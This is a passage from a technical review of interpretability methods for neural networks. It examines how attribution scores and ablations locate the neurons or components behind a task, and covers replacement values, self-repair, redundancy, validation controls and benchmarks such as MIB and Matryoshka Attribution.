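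The count of 85 somewhat overstates the variety, because circuits that differ by a single connection are counted separately. But keeping only the smallest circuits still sometimes left more than one. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size and fell as the same network was trained on more functions, at least up to four. Language models are far larger and trained on far more tasks, so the experiment can't be used to predict how many equally good circuits they contain.

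The later study by the same group contains a likely example in a real language model. In Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, two variants of integrated gradients produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections for the task of completing a range of years. The circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.086, which corresponds to three shared connections. Yet they matched the full model almost equally well, giving a different answer from it on 20% and 19% of prompts.

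For indirect object identification, the overlap was even lower, at 0.071, but this is much weaker evidence about whether the circuit is unique. The two circuits had six and nine connections, and each disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts, so there is no particular reason to expect them to match.

To change a model's behaviour, it is enough to find one set of neurons that works, even if other sets would also work. But a claim that a function is located in certain neurons requires ruling out the alternatives, and Méloux and colleagues argue that the usual criteria cannot do this.

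Deleting either the rows selected by LRP or those selected by integrated gradients was enough to cause refusal. Eswar and colleagues infer that refusal is redundant, meaning that many different sets of rows can produce it. But the deleted rows promote compliance, so the result is what one would expect if compliance depended on both sets. If the sets were backups for each other, deleting either one alone would have left compliance intact.

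## What happens when the selected neurons are ablated

An ablation can mislead because of backups, and also because removing a neuron means giving it some other value. The measured damage depends on which value the researcher picks.

### From a ranked list to measured damage

Captum's tutorial on a deep learning recommender model is a plain example of attribution-guided ablation. The network predicts whether a user will click on an advertisement, and the procedure has four steps:

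1. Choose the last hidden layer, which has 256 neurons, and use the predicted probability of a click as the target.
2. Score every neuron by conductance, with ten steps from an all-zero input. The model gives this input a click probability of 0.2.
3. Look at the 82 ads with a predicted probability above 0.6. On these ads, 24 neurons always score exactly zero, and another 45 never score above zero.
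4. Ablate those neurons and measure the model's accuracy again.

The tutorial leaves the fourth step to the reader. According to the tutorial, ablating the 24 zero-scoring neurons reduces missed clicks and improves the F1 score, which accounts for both missed clicks and false alarms. It gives no measurements, explaining that they would take too long.

The claim is doubtful for the 82 ads themselves. The layer feeds a single output through a weighted sum, so a score of exactly zero almost certainly means the neuron stayed at zero along the whole path or its weight is zero. In either case, zeroing the neuron doesn't change the output. Any improvement must come from ads outside the 82, on which some of these neurons may be active.

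The 45 other neurons may not be safe to remove, even though they appear to lower the click probability. Conductance compares each activation with its value on the all-zero input, while ablation usually sets the activation to zero. Suppose a neuron with an output weight of +1 has an activation of 3 on the all-zero input and 2 on an ad. Its score is negative because its activation fell, but zeroing it lowers the predicted click probability. Even a neuron that does lower the click probability may be useful on ads that nobody clicks, and the selection ignored those ads.

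### What to put in a neuron's place

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value does damage. Deletion removes the information the activation carried about the current input. Spoofing inserts false information, which can make later layers treat the input as a different one or give them a contradictory mixture of activations that never occurred in training. Deletion is the relevant effect for finding out what a neuron contributes, but an ablation measures both effects together.

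Zero ablation removes everything the neuron adds to the residual stream. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current input, and zeroing removes both. If a neuron is rarely near zero, later layers were rarely trained without its average contribution, and they may malfunction for reasons unrelated to the task.

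Mean ablation keeps a neuron's average activation and removes only the deviation from it. This disturbs later layers less, although the neuron may never actually take the mean value.

Resampling replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on another, randomly chosen input. This is always a value the neuron can take, but it carries information about the wrong input. For example, one neuron may encode a plural subject while all the others encode a singular one. Using a paired prompt instead of a random input limits such contradictions because the two prompts are mostly the same, but it also pushes the model towards the other prompt's answer.

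Peak ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its most common value. The researcher sorts the neuron's activations into narrow bins and takes the middle of the fullest bin. The idea is that a neuron has a resting value and departs from it when the input contains something relevant. A neuron with two common values has no obvious resting value, so the chosen value may be misleading on many inputs.

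Optimal ablation searches for the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss when the neuron is fixed at a.

The loss measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the intact model's. Li and Janson start with the mean as the constant and improve it by gradient descent. Any constant deletes all the information that the neuron carried about the input, so any difference in damage between two constants must come from spoofing. Random resampling also deletes all this information, and its expected damage is an average over the damage done by individual constants, so it can't be less than the damage done by the best one. Optimal ablation may still involve some spoofing, since every possible value might convey something to the later layers.

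Suppose the target equals the activation of one neuron, which is 1 on eight prompts and 6 on two. The mean is 2 and the most common value is 1. The table shows how far each replacement moves the target on average.

| Replacement | Value | Average squared change | Average absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Mean | 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Resampled | 1 or 6 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Peak | 1 | 5 | 1 |
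| Optimal | 2 for squared change, 1 for absolute change | 4 | 1 |

By the first measure, setting the neurons' activations to zero does twice as much damage as setting them to their mean, although both replacements delete the same information. The optimal constant depends on the measure of damage, and here it equals the mean for one measure and the peak for the other.

If a neuron's activation were 3 on every prompt, its mean, peak and optimal values would all be 3, and replacing the activation with any of them would do no damage. Zeroing it might still destroy the model's performance. The 12 neurons that Qwen3-0.6B needed for questions about capitals were close to this case because their activations hardly varied. Li and Janson's method would therefore treat most of the harm from zeroing such neurons as spoofing. That is reasonable for finding neurons that carry information about the input,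 but not for finding the neurons the model needs.

### How much the replacement value matters

Li and Janson compared the ablation methods on attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 Small, using the indirect object identification task. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. They also compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking obtained from activations on paired prompts. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zeroing.

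The replacement value also affected how good a known circuit looked. Earlier researchers had worked out by hand which connections GPT-2 Small uses for this task. Li and Janson ablated everything outside that circuit and compared the damage with what happened when they kept other circuits instead. With optimal constants, keeping the best circuit of the same size caused only 29% less damage. With the other replacement values, they found smaller circuits that, when kept, resulted in 84 to 85% less damage. A researcher could therefore conclude that the handmade circuit was nearly as good as possible or very poor, depending on the replacement value.

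*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) proposed peak ablation and tested it on randomly chosen neurons. These neurons are coordinates inside attention heads, not MLP neurons. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions after half of these neurons were ablated.

| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large | ViT (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
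| None | 55.1 | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Peak | 44.5 | 51.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Resampled | 26.0–29.9 | 17.9–27.0 | 16.1–24.8 | 39.3 |

Peak ablation did the least damage in the three language models, but it was only slightly better than mean ablation, and the difference was clearly larger than the variation between random selections only in Mistral. When 90% of the neurons in RoBERTa were ablated, zeroing left 11.2% of predictions correct, compared with 6.4% for peak ablation. Resampling looks especially bad partly because the replacement activations came from random characters, random tokens, machine-generated text or random pixels. Activations from ordinary text might have done less damage.

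The study left out MLP neurons because their activation functions are biased towards positive values, which makes their distributions harder to analyse. Its results therefore don't show which replacement is best for the neurons that attribution studies usually select.

More recent comparisons give mixed results:

- *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares zero and mean ablation of the top 1% of units for various grammatical tasks. The resulting drops in accuracy had a correlation of at least 0.988 in five model families, where average activations were almost exactly zero. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero.
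- In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), a study of models that score chatbot answers, mean ablation of selected neurons gave more variable results than zero ablation. The researchers used zeros from then on. But a stable result can still be a poor estimate of a neuron's contribution.
- *Thinking Sparks!* also prefers zeros, because mean ablation often failed to distinguish between groups of heads in preliminary tests. It interprets a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads when nothing takes their place.

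Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer an explanation for some of these differences. They studied how four chat models judge statements as true or false, using pairs of statements that differ in one fact. They place every replacement value on a scale where +1 is the neuron's activation on the current statement, −1 is its activation on the paired statement, and 0 is halfway between. If the two activations are a and a′, and m is their midpoint, a replacement value v has a dose of

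λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a).

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. For the true statement, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −4, which is four times as far past the midpoint as the false statement's activation. For the false statement, setting it to zero gives a dose of +4, which strengthens the signal that the statement is false. Zeroing the neuron therefore pushes the model towards "false" in both cases. The experimenter did not choose either dose, and both would be different for another pair of statements.

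### When either of two neurons is enough

No choice of replacement value solves the problem of redundancy. Suppose the target is

F = min(1, h₁ + h₂), with h₁ = h₂ = 1.

The two activations sum to 2, but F cannot exceed 1, so it is saturated. A small change in either activation leaves F at 1, so both gradients are 0, and gradient times activation gives both neurons a score of 0. Zeroing one neuron reduces the sum to 1 and leaves F at 1, while zeroing both reduces F to 0.

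| Neurons set to zero | F | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 1 |

Here the gradient and single ablation both give each neuron a score of 0, even though the model needs at least one of them. Integrated gradients do better if both activations move from 0 to 1 together. The gradient is then 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each neuron scores ½ and the scores add up to 1. If each activation moves separately while the other stays at 1, both neurons score 0 again.

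When any one of ten redundant neurons is enough to produce the output, integrated gradients gives each a score of 1/10. A researcher who ablates only nine of them sees no damage and may conclude that the scores were wrong, but ablating the tenth as well destroys the output. A fixed cut-off can therefore make correct scores look useless if it leaves out even one of the redundant neurons.

### How later layers compensate for a removed part

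In the example above, the second neuron does not change when the first is ablated. In self-repair, by contrast, later parts of the network change their output, which makes up for some of the loss.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 prompts about facts. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. They expected the logit of the model's top answer to fall by at least as much as the layer had directly contributed, since replacing its output might also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less.

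When attention layers were ablated in one model, later layers compensated in two ways. A later attention layer contributed more to the answer, and late MLP blocks that normally suppress the top answer suppressed it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses restored about 70% of the loss. An earlier explanation was that models learn to compensate because dropout randomly disables parts of them during training, but this model was trained without dropout.

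Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They define self-repair as the part of a head's lost direct contribution that does not appear as a drop in the final logit. If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many late heads showed self-repair on average, but it varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the repair exceeded the original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

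Part of the effect comes from normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the final normalisation layer divides by a smaller number and scales up everything that remains. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after ablation,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution.

Suppose the original logit is 15, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and the lost contribution is 0.5. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% difference in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution, though they consider this figure rough. The replacement value also affects how often the divisor shrinks. For one head in Pythia-160M, it shrank on 91% of the tokens they examined with resampling, 99% with the mean and 100% with zero.

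Individual neurons also contribute to self-repair. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. Without the head, the neuron no longer subtracts 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one head restored 10% of the head's direct contribution in more than 40% of cases. In Pythia-160M, the neurons involved changed from prompt to prompt, and no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens with the most repair.

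A gradient score already includes this kind of anti-erasure. The gradient passes through the later neuron, so the head's score is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, which is exactly the effect of removing the head. Agreement between the score and the ablation therefore does not show that the head contributed only 0.3.

### Whether the compensation exists before the ablation

Newer work suggests that much of self-repair happens even in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed the previous layer's contribution during an ordinary forward pass. The cosine similarity between adjacent layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions.

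This pattern was absent early in pretraining and grew stronger later. When the researchers strengthened or weakened one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. An ablation would therefore remove part of the correction along with the output being corrected, which would look like self-repair. This cannot fully explain self-repair, because GPT-2 did not show the pattern, yet researchers first described backup heads in GPT-2 Small.

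Ahmad and colleagues measured such opposition at the level of neurons. In each of their four models, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. They gave these core neurons different doses and measured the contribution of later neurons and other directions. Within the range of natural activations, the contribution followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ.

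"Own" is the part that does not depend on the core neurons' dose. A negative γ means the later neuron opposes the core neurons, and Ahmad and colleagues call such a neuron a counterweight. Of the 81 directions they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at intermediate doses, explaining 65 to 91% of the variance depending on the model.

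The equation helps explain why a neuron can look inactive before an ablation and important afterwards. Suppose own = 2 and γ = −2. In the intact model, λ is 1, so the neuron's net contribution is 0. Removing the distinction between true and false from the core neurons sets λ to 0, which raises the contribution to 2. The neuron seems to switch on as a backup, although its relation to the core neurons has not changed.

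Ahmad and colleagues argue that this single mechanism explains self-repair, whereas Rushing and Nanda thought a single explanation unlikely. The evidence for a single mechanism is still limited, coming mainly from one true-or-false task and from directions chosen because they promote or suppress words about truth. The straight line also holds only for natural activations, and zeroing a neuron can move its activation far outside that range. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, much less than in Rushing and Nanda's study, so the causes of self-repair may differ between tasks and kinds of ablation.

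Compensation seems to depend on what the removed part computed, not just on the size of the disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports this for an image model, after comparing block ablations with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to the blocks' content.

Self-repair makes ablation underestimate a component's effect in the intact model. Rushing and Nanda argue that this is a less serious problem for finding circuits than for measuring effects, because repair is usually incomplete and a few components matter far more than the rest. Even if repair hides 70% of a very large effect, the remainder may still stand out. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be misclassified.

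### Single and joint ablation in small transformers

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, shows how much the results of single and joint ablations can differ. Ye trained four-layer transformers to reverse or sort lists of numbers, using up to ten random seeds for each task. Ye then ranked each model's 20 components (16 attention heads and four MLP blocks) by gradient size and by the accuracy lost when a component's output was replaced by its mean, measuring both on lists longer than those used in training.

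The average rank correlation was 0.72 for reversal and 0.27 for sorting. Correlations for individual sorting models ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Replacing outputs with zeros instead of means gave similar averages of 0.73 and 0.34, so the mean baseline doesn't explain the difference between the tasks.

Ye calls components "Gradient Bloats" if they rank at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation. In the sorting models, ablating a single Bloat lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while ablating all of a model's Bloats together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye concludes that the Bloats form a redundant group whose members compensate for one another.

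The paper describes the joint damage as 14 times greater than individual results predict, but 14 is the joint drop divided by the average single drop. If the effects simply added up, the joint drop would equal the sum of the single drops. Ye counted 35 such attention heads across the ten sorting models, or 3.5 per model. If those were the components ablated, the single drops would add up to about 11 points, and the joint drop would be about four times that. In one model, the average single drop was 9 points and the joint drop was only 14, less than the 18 points that two average drops would add up to.

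The result may also have an explanation other than redundancy, because Ye measured accuracy. Suppose the right answer's logit exceeds its rival's by h₁ + h₂ − 0.5, where h₁ and h₂ are the activations of two neurons. If both activations equal 1, the lead is 1.5. Removing one neuron reduces the lead to 0.5, so the answer is still right, but removing both makes it wrong. Accuracy falls only when both are removed, even though the lead is linear in the activations and neither neuron compensates for the other. Measuring the logits as well as accuracy would help distinguish this case from redundancy.

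Ye's results are also weak evidence about neuron attribution. The scores are the sizes of weight gradients in whole heads and MLP blocks, which measure how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights. They do not multiply a neuron's activation by its gradient or compare the activation with a baseline. The error is also in the opposite direction, since Ye's supposedly redundant components have large gradients, while the two redundant neurons in the example above have gradients of zero.

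In the sorting models, removing high-gradient components caused an average drop of 25.4 points, compared with 13.9 points for the low-gradient "Hidden Heroes" that Ye considers essential. The gradients may therefore have correctly identified an important group, even though most of its members seemed unimportant when removed alone.

### When the test repeats the score's assumptions

Ablation can share the assumptions of the attribution score it is used to check, although researchers often treat it as an independent test. In the earlier example with "86 + 15", a zero baseline gave the highest score to a neuron that is active on every prompt. Zero ablation would confirm that choice, because removing that neuron does more damage than removing either of the others. With a paired prompt as the baseline, the neuron that responds to the final digit scored highest, and replacing activations with those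 from the paired prompt would confirm that choice too. Each test uses the same baseline as the score it confirms, so neither shows which baseline was right.

Han and colleagues used activations from paired prompts both to score neurons and to ablate them in the main test. A large drop in performance therefore shows that the gradient approximation worked, but is weaker evidence that the neurons would matter under another kind of ablation. They made the test less circular by also measuring the damage on other tasks and trying mean and zero ablation.

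Selecting neurons and measuring the effect of ablating them on the same prompts can also make unimportant neurons look important. Suppose none of 100,000 neurons has any effect on average, but removing a neuron randomly raises or lowers the target by 1 on each prompt. Over 100 prompts, the 100 neurons with the highest averages will appear to contribute about 0.34 each. Removing them on those same prompts repeats the same random effects. If the effects add up, the target drops by about 34, whereas the expected drop on new prompts is zero.

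Separate test prompts solve this problem. Li and Subramani used them, as did the study of grammatical agreement, which selected neurons on 500 sentence pairs and tested them on another 500. Optimal ablation needs the same precaution because it fits the replacement value to data. But if the new prompts are written from the same template, neurons that respond to the template can still score well, and new prompts don't remove the effect of a shared baseline.

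### Neurons that the scores miss

Ablating only the selected neurons doesn't test neurons with mistakenly low scores, such as the two in F = min(1, h₁ + h₂) under gradient times activation. Keeping the selected neurons and ablating the rest can reveal that the selection is missing some, but not always. If the selection contains h₁ but not h₂, F stays at 1 and the selection looks complete.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that any score based only on a unit's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model can fail to distinguish a backup unit from an irrelevant one. They constructed a case in which the two units have identical values for all three measures, even though the backup becomes important once the main unit is removed.

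In GPT-2 Small, three attention heads do most of the copying of the right name in indirect object identification, and earlier research identified eight backup heads. In a later test, removing the three main heads reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing the backups as well reduced the lead by 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects.

Gong and colleagues then ranked the other 141 heads by several methods. The table shows how often each method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head, where 0.5 is chance.

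| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.58 |
| Single ablation | 0.60 |
| Attribution patching | 0.65 |
| AtP\* with GradDrop | 0.67 |
| Growth in ablation effect after removing the main heads | 0.94 |

The last method, conditional co-ablation, ablates each head in the intact model and again after removing the main heads, then ranks heads by how much the effect grows. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage reduced the result to 0.40, so the method does not just find heads that matter in any damaged model. However, the researcher must already know the main heads, and the test involved heads rather than neurons.

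Gong and colleagues computed AtP\* scores before and after removing the main heads and used the difference. The result was 0.938, almost as good as with exact ablations, so the gradient itself was not the main obstacle. For neurons, this suggests recomputing the scores after ablating the first selection, which takes far less compute than ablating every remaining neuron.

Ablating random subsets, as in the statistical check described earlier, can also find redundant neurons without selecting them first. If each subset includes each of the two neurons in F with probability ½, ablation causes an average drop of ½ when the subset contains h₁ and no drop when it doesn't. But with ten redundant neurons, only one in 512 of the subsets that contain a given neuron also contains the other nine, so a researcher would need many more trials to notice the group.

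## Controls and benchmarks that test a claimed location

If accuracy falls after an ablation, the ablated neurons may carry out the task. But removing any neurons from those layers might do similar damage, or the replacement values might have disrupted later layers. A researcher can test each of these alternatives with a separate control.

| Doubt | Control |
|---|---|
| Ablating any set of this size would do the same damage | Ablate random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer |
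| The neurons support many tasks | Ablate the sets selected for other tasks |
| The neurons matter only on the prompts used to select them | Measure the damage on new prompts |
| The damage comes from the replacement value | Repeat the ablation with a second value, such as the mean instead of zero |
| The neurons back each other up | Ablate them singly and all together |
| The scores missed important neurons | Ablate a random sample of low-scoring neurons |

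Random sets have to contain the same number of neurons in each layer as the selected set, because removing neurons does more damage in some layers than in others. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) zeroed neurons to make language models forget memorised texts. They left out the lowest layer because removing neurons there damaged the model's memory of every text. Removing a set concentrated in that layer would do more damage than removing random neurons from the whole model, whatever the set's neurons did. Eswar and colleagues found a similar effect in one of their rankings using layer-matched deletions.

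Outperforming a random set of neurons is also an easy test to pass. Chang and colleagues found that zeroing a random 0.5% of neurons per layer lowered accuracy on a memorised text by at most 0.5 percentage points. Zeroing neurons chosen only because they added large vectors to the residual stream lowered it by 25 to 30 points.

Zeroing the neurons with the highest attribution scores sometimes changes a model's predictions no more than zeroing random neurons does. Yu and colleagues zeroed the 100 neurons with the highest integrated-gradients scores in three small models. In OPT-125m, this changed 32% of fact-checking predictions, compared with 0.1% for 100 random neurons. But it changed no predictions on commonsense questions, where zeroing random neurons changed 0.7%. In Pythia-410m, the effects of zeroing selected and random neurons differed by at most 0.2 percentage points on each of the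 three tasks.

A second replacement value costs little because the neurons are already selected. Arora and colleagues, for example, repeated their mean-ablation tests with zeros.

Testing a random sample of low-scoring neurons can miss many that have an effect. If ablating 300 of them one at a time has no effect, a researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the low-scoring neurons have an effect. But 1% of the neurons in the smallest model in Li and Subramani's study is about 2,300. Single ablations also miss redundant neurons, so it helps to ablate the whole sample together as well.

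### A worked audit

Suppose a researcher has selected neurons for a task and measures accuracy on new prompts.

| Neurons set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| The task's own set | 40% |
| Matched random sets, on average | 80% |
| Other tasks' sets, on average | 60% |

Necessity is (80 − 40) / 90 = 0.44. Removing the task's own set lowers the score by 50 points, and removing the other tasks' sets lowers it by 30, so the specificity gap is 50 − 30 = 20 points. If these losses add up, about 10 of the 50 points come from removing that many neurons of any kind, 20 from removing neurons that several tasks use, and 20 from removing neurons that matter more to this task than to the others.

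The researcher tries 99 random sets, because a few could be unrepresentative by chance. If none does as much damage as the selected set, the p-value is (0 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.01. This is because, if the selected set were just another random draw, it would have a 1 in 100 chance of being the most damaging of the 100. If three random sets did at least as much damage, the p-value would be 0.04. A small p-value rules out only the explanation that any matched set would do as much damage, and doesn't show that the selected set is specific to the task.

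An average across other tasks can hide an exception. Suppose accuracy on the tested task is 75%, 75%, 70% and 20% after removing the neurons located for each of four other tasks. The average is 60%, but removing the fourth task's neurons does more damage than removing the tested task's own. Researchers should therefore report the result for every pair of tasks.

The replacement value could also change the conclusion. Suppose replacing activations with their means leaves 75% accuracy for the task's own set and 88% for random sets. Necessity is then (88 − 75) / 90 = 0.14, so most of the apparent necessity depended on replacing activations with zeros.

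### Planting the answer in advance

These controls test the consequences of selecting particular neurons, but they can't show whether those are the right ones, because nobody knows which neurons are right. Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by storing new text in neurons they had chosen themselves. Their design is still useful, although the models they used are now old.

One benchmark used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and models trained on older text. For each sentence, the researchers picked a random 1% of the neurons' output vectors and trained only those until the model had memorised the sentence. Each attribution method then selected 1% of the neurons in every layer. The table shows what percentage of the altered neurons each method found.

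| Method | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete (learned mask) | 49.5 | 29.7 | 34.3 |
| Slimming (learned mask) | 48.1 | 19.3 | 37.0 |
| Zeroing one neuron at a time | 24.9 | 4.1 | 10.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 20.5 | 4.3 | 11.6 |
| Size of the neuron's contribution to the residual stream | 3.0 | 2.1 | 7.8 |
| Random choice | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The two best methods come from pruning, which shrinks networks by removing unneeded parts. Both multiply each neuron's activation by an adjustable number, called its mask value. Training adjusts the mask values to keep the sentence probable while the model's weights stay frozen, and a penalty pushes the values towards zero. Both methods then select the neurons with the highest mask values. One of them, Hard Concrete, also pushes the values towards 0 or 1, so that training resembles the eventual ablation.

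Zeroing each neuron measures its individual effect exactly, yet it did about as well as integrated gradients, so the gradient approximation was not the main problem. Chang and colleagues think the masks did better because they are trained on many neurons at once.

The planted answer is imperfect because, as the researchers acknowledge, some altered neurons may contribute nothing to recalling the sentence. Unaltered neurons may also contribute, but selecting them counts as a mistake. Altering only 0.1% of the vectors gave higher recall for every method. With that setting, integrated gradients found 18% of the altered neurons in Pythia 2.8B and 29% in Pythia 6.9B, slightly fewer than the crude measure of contribution size (22% and 34%).

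A second test zeroed the neurons selected for texts that the models had memorised during their original training. In Pythia 6.9B, zeroing Hard Concrete's top 0.5% in each layer lowered accuracy on the chosen text by 57.7 points and on other memorised texts by 14.7. For integrated gradients, the figures were 32.3 and 4.9. Hard Concrete's learned mask found neurons that were more necessary for the chosen text, but integrated gradients did less collateral damage relative to its effect on that text. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing Hard Concrete's neurons often did the most collateral damage to related texts, such as other postal addresses. These texts may share neurons, in which case no method could separate them.

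### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which was used in earlier sections to compare versions of integrated gradients. It covers indirect object identification, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours and the ARC science questions, in four models from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt pairs are fixed, so each task is defined the same way for every method. The final scores come from a hidden test set, which for indirect object identification contains names and objects that do not appear in the public data.

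Each method ranks a model's attention heads and MLP blocks, or the connections between them. The benchmark then keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on up to 100%, and replaces the activations of the rest with those from the paired prompt. It computes faithfulness from the logit difference, as Arora and colleagues did for verb agreement, and scales it so that the full model scores 1 and a model with everything replaced scores 0.

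A circuit can exceed 1 if it leaves out components that suppress the right answer. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two scores:

- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Higher is better, so it rewards finding components that promote the right answer.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1. Zero is best, so it rewards matching the model, including the components that work against the right answer.

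Suppose faithfulness is 0.5 over half the range of sizes and 1.5 over the other half. CPR is then 1, the same as for a circuit that matches the model at every size, but CMD is 0.5.

The benchmark also includes a model trained to perform indirect object identification with a known circuit. Each method is scored by how often it ranks a true connection above a false one, with 0.5 as chance. IG-activations scored 0.81, attribution patching 0.73 and IG-inputs 0.71. Patching each connection exactly scored only 0.28, well below chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is partly because patching is so slow that they used fewer examples, and partly because the effects of replacing single connections may not predict the effect of replacing many together.

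Gradient methods can also be improved. The *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked well in a competition based on this benchmark.

### How Matryoshka Attribution learns a ranking

In 2025, IG-inputs had the best average on both scores. A learned mask has since overtaken it. *Matryoshka attribution*, published in September 2026, trains one mask for all circuit sizes at once, where older methods need a separate mask for each size. It works as follows:

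1. Give every component a score of zero.
2. Pick a random pair of prompts and a random budget k, the number of components to keep.
3. Convert each score s into a mask value α = σ(s + c), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and c is chosen so that the mask values add up to k.
4. Run the model on the first prompt, but mix each component's output with its output on the second prompt, in the proportions α and 1 − α.
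5. Use the gradient of the logit difference to raise the scores of components that are more useful to keep and lower the others.
6. Repeat from step 2, then rank the components by their final scores.

For example, if two components have scores of 2 and 0 and the budget is 1, c is −1 and the mask values are 0.73 and 0.27. Raising the budget raises both values but never reverses their order, so smaller circuits always fit inside larger ones, like the nesting dolls the method is named after.

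The first step closely resembles integrated gradients. All the scores are still zero, so every component has the same mask value, t = k/N, where N is the number of components. Different budgets therefore take the gradient at different points between the fully replaced run and the intact one. With plain gradient descent, the expected first update is proportional to

(integrated gradients for the component) − (the average over all components),

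except that each point on the path has a weight of 6t(1 − t), which favours the middle. A different way of choosing budgets removes this weighting. The integrated gradients here are of the IG-inputs kind.

By the later steps, the scores have diverged, so low-scoring components are mostly replaced. The gradient then reflects how useful each component is when the circuit contains mainly high-scoring ones, which is much closer to what the benchmark measures.

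### Where gradient methods stand now

At the time of the paper, Matryoshka Attribution led the official leaderboard for ranking connections, with an average score of 5.6 to the runner-up's 1.95. The paper also tested many methods on whole heads and MLP blocks. The table shows each method's average over 12 model-task combinations in the validation data and the number of passes it needs per task.

| Method | Passes | CPR | Compactness |
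|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, one gradient | 100–1,000 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP | 100–1,000 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| IG-inputs, 5 steps | 500–5,000 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| IG-inputs, 10 steps | 1,000–10,000 | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| IG-inputs, 30 steps | 3,000–30,000 | 1.29 | 0.46 |
| Exact replacement, one at a time | 63,000–144,000 | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Differentiable binary masking (learned mask) | 3,000 | 1.48 | 0.31 |
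| Matryoshka Attribution | 500 | 2.06 | 0.48 |

The passes are backward, except for exact replacement, which uses only forward passes. Integrated gradients improved greatly from 5 to 10 steps, but not from 10 to 30. With 10 steps, they beat exact replacement, probably because many components change together along the path. Conductance with 5 steps averaged 0.83, almost the same as IG-inputs, so the choice between these two formulas mattered little for large components. Switching off the learning in Matryoshka Attribution lowered its CPR to 1.33, about the level of integrated gradients.

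Compactness is the measure on which integrated gradients remain competitive. It is the share of prompts on which the circuit still ranks the right answer above the wrong one, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. This gives small circuits much more influence than they have in CPR, which gives half its weight to circuits containing 50% to 100% of the model. For connections, five-step integrated gradients had an average compactness of 0.93 on the validation data, compared with 0.83 for Matryoshka Attribution, even though Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR (6.59 against 1.56). Choosing small budgets more often during training let Matryoshka Attribution overtake integrated gradients on compactness but somewhat lowered its CPR.

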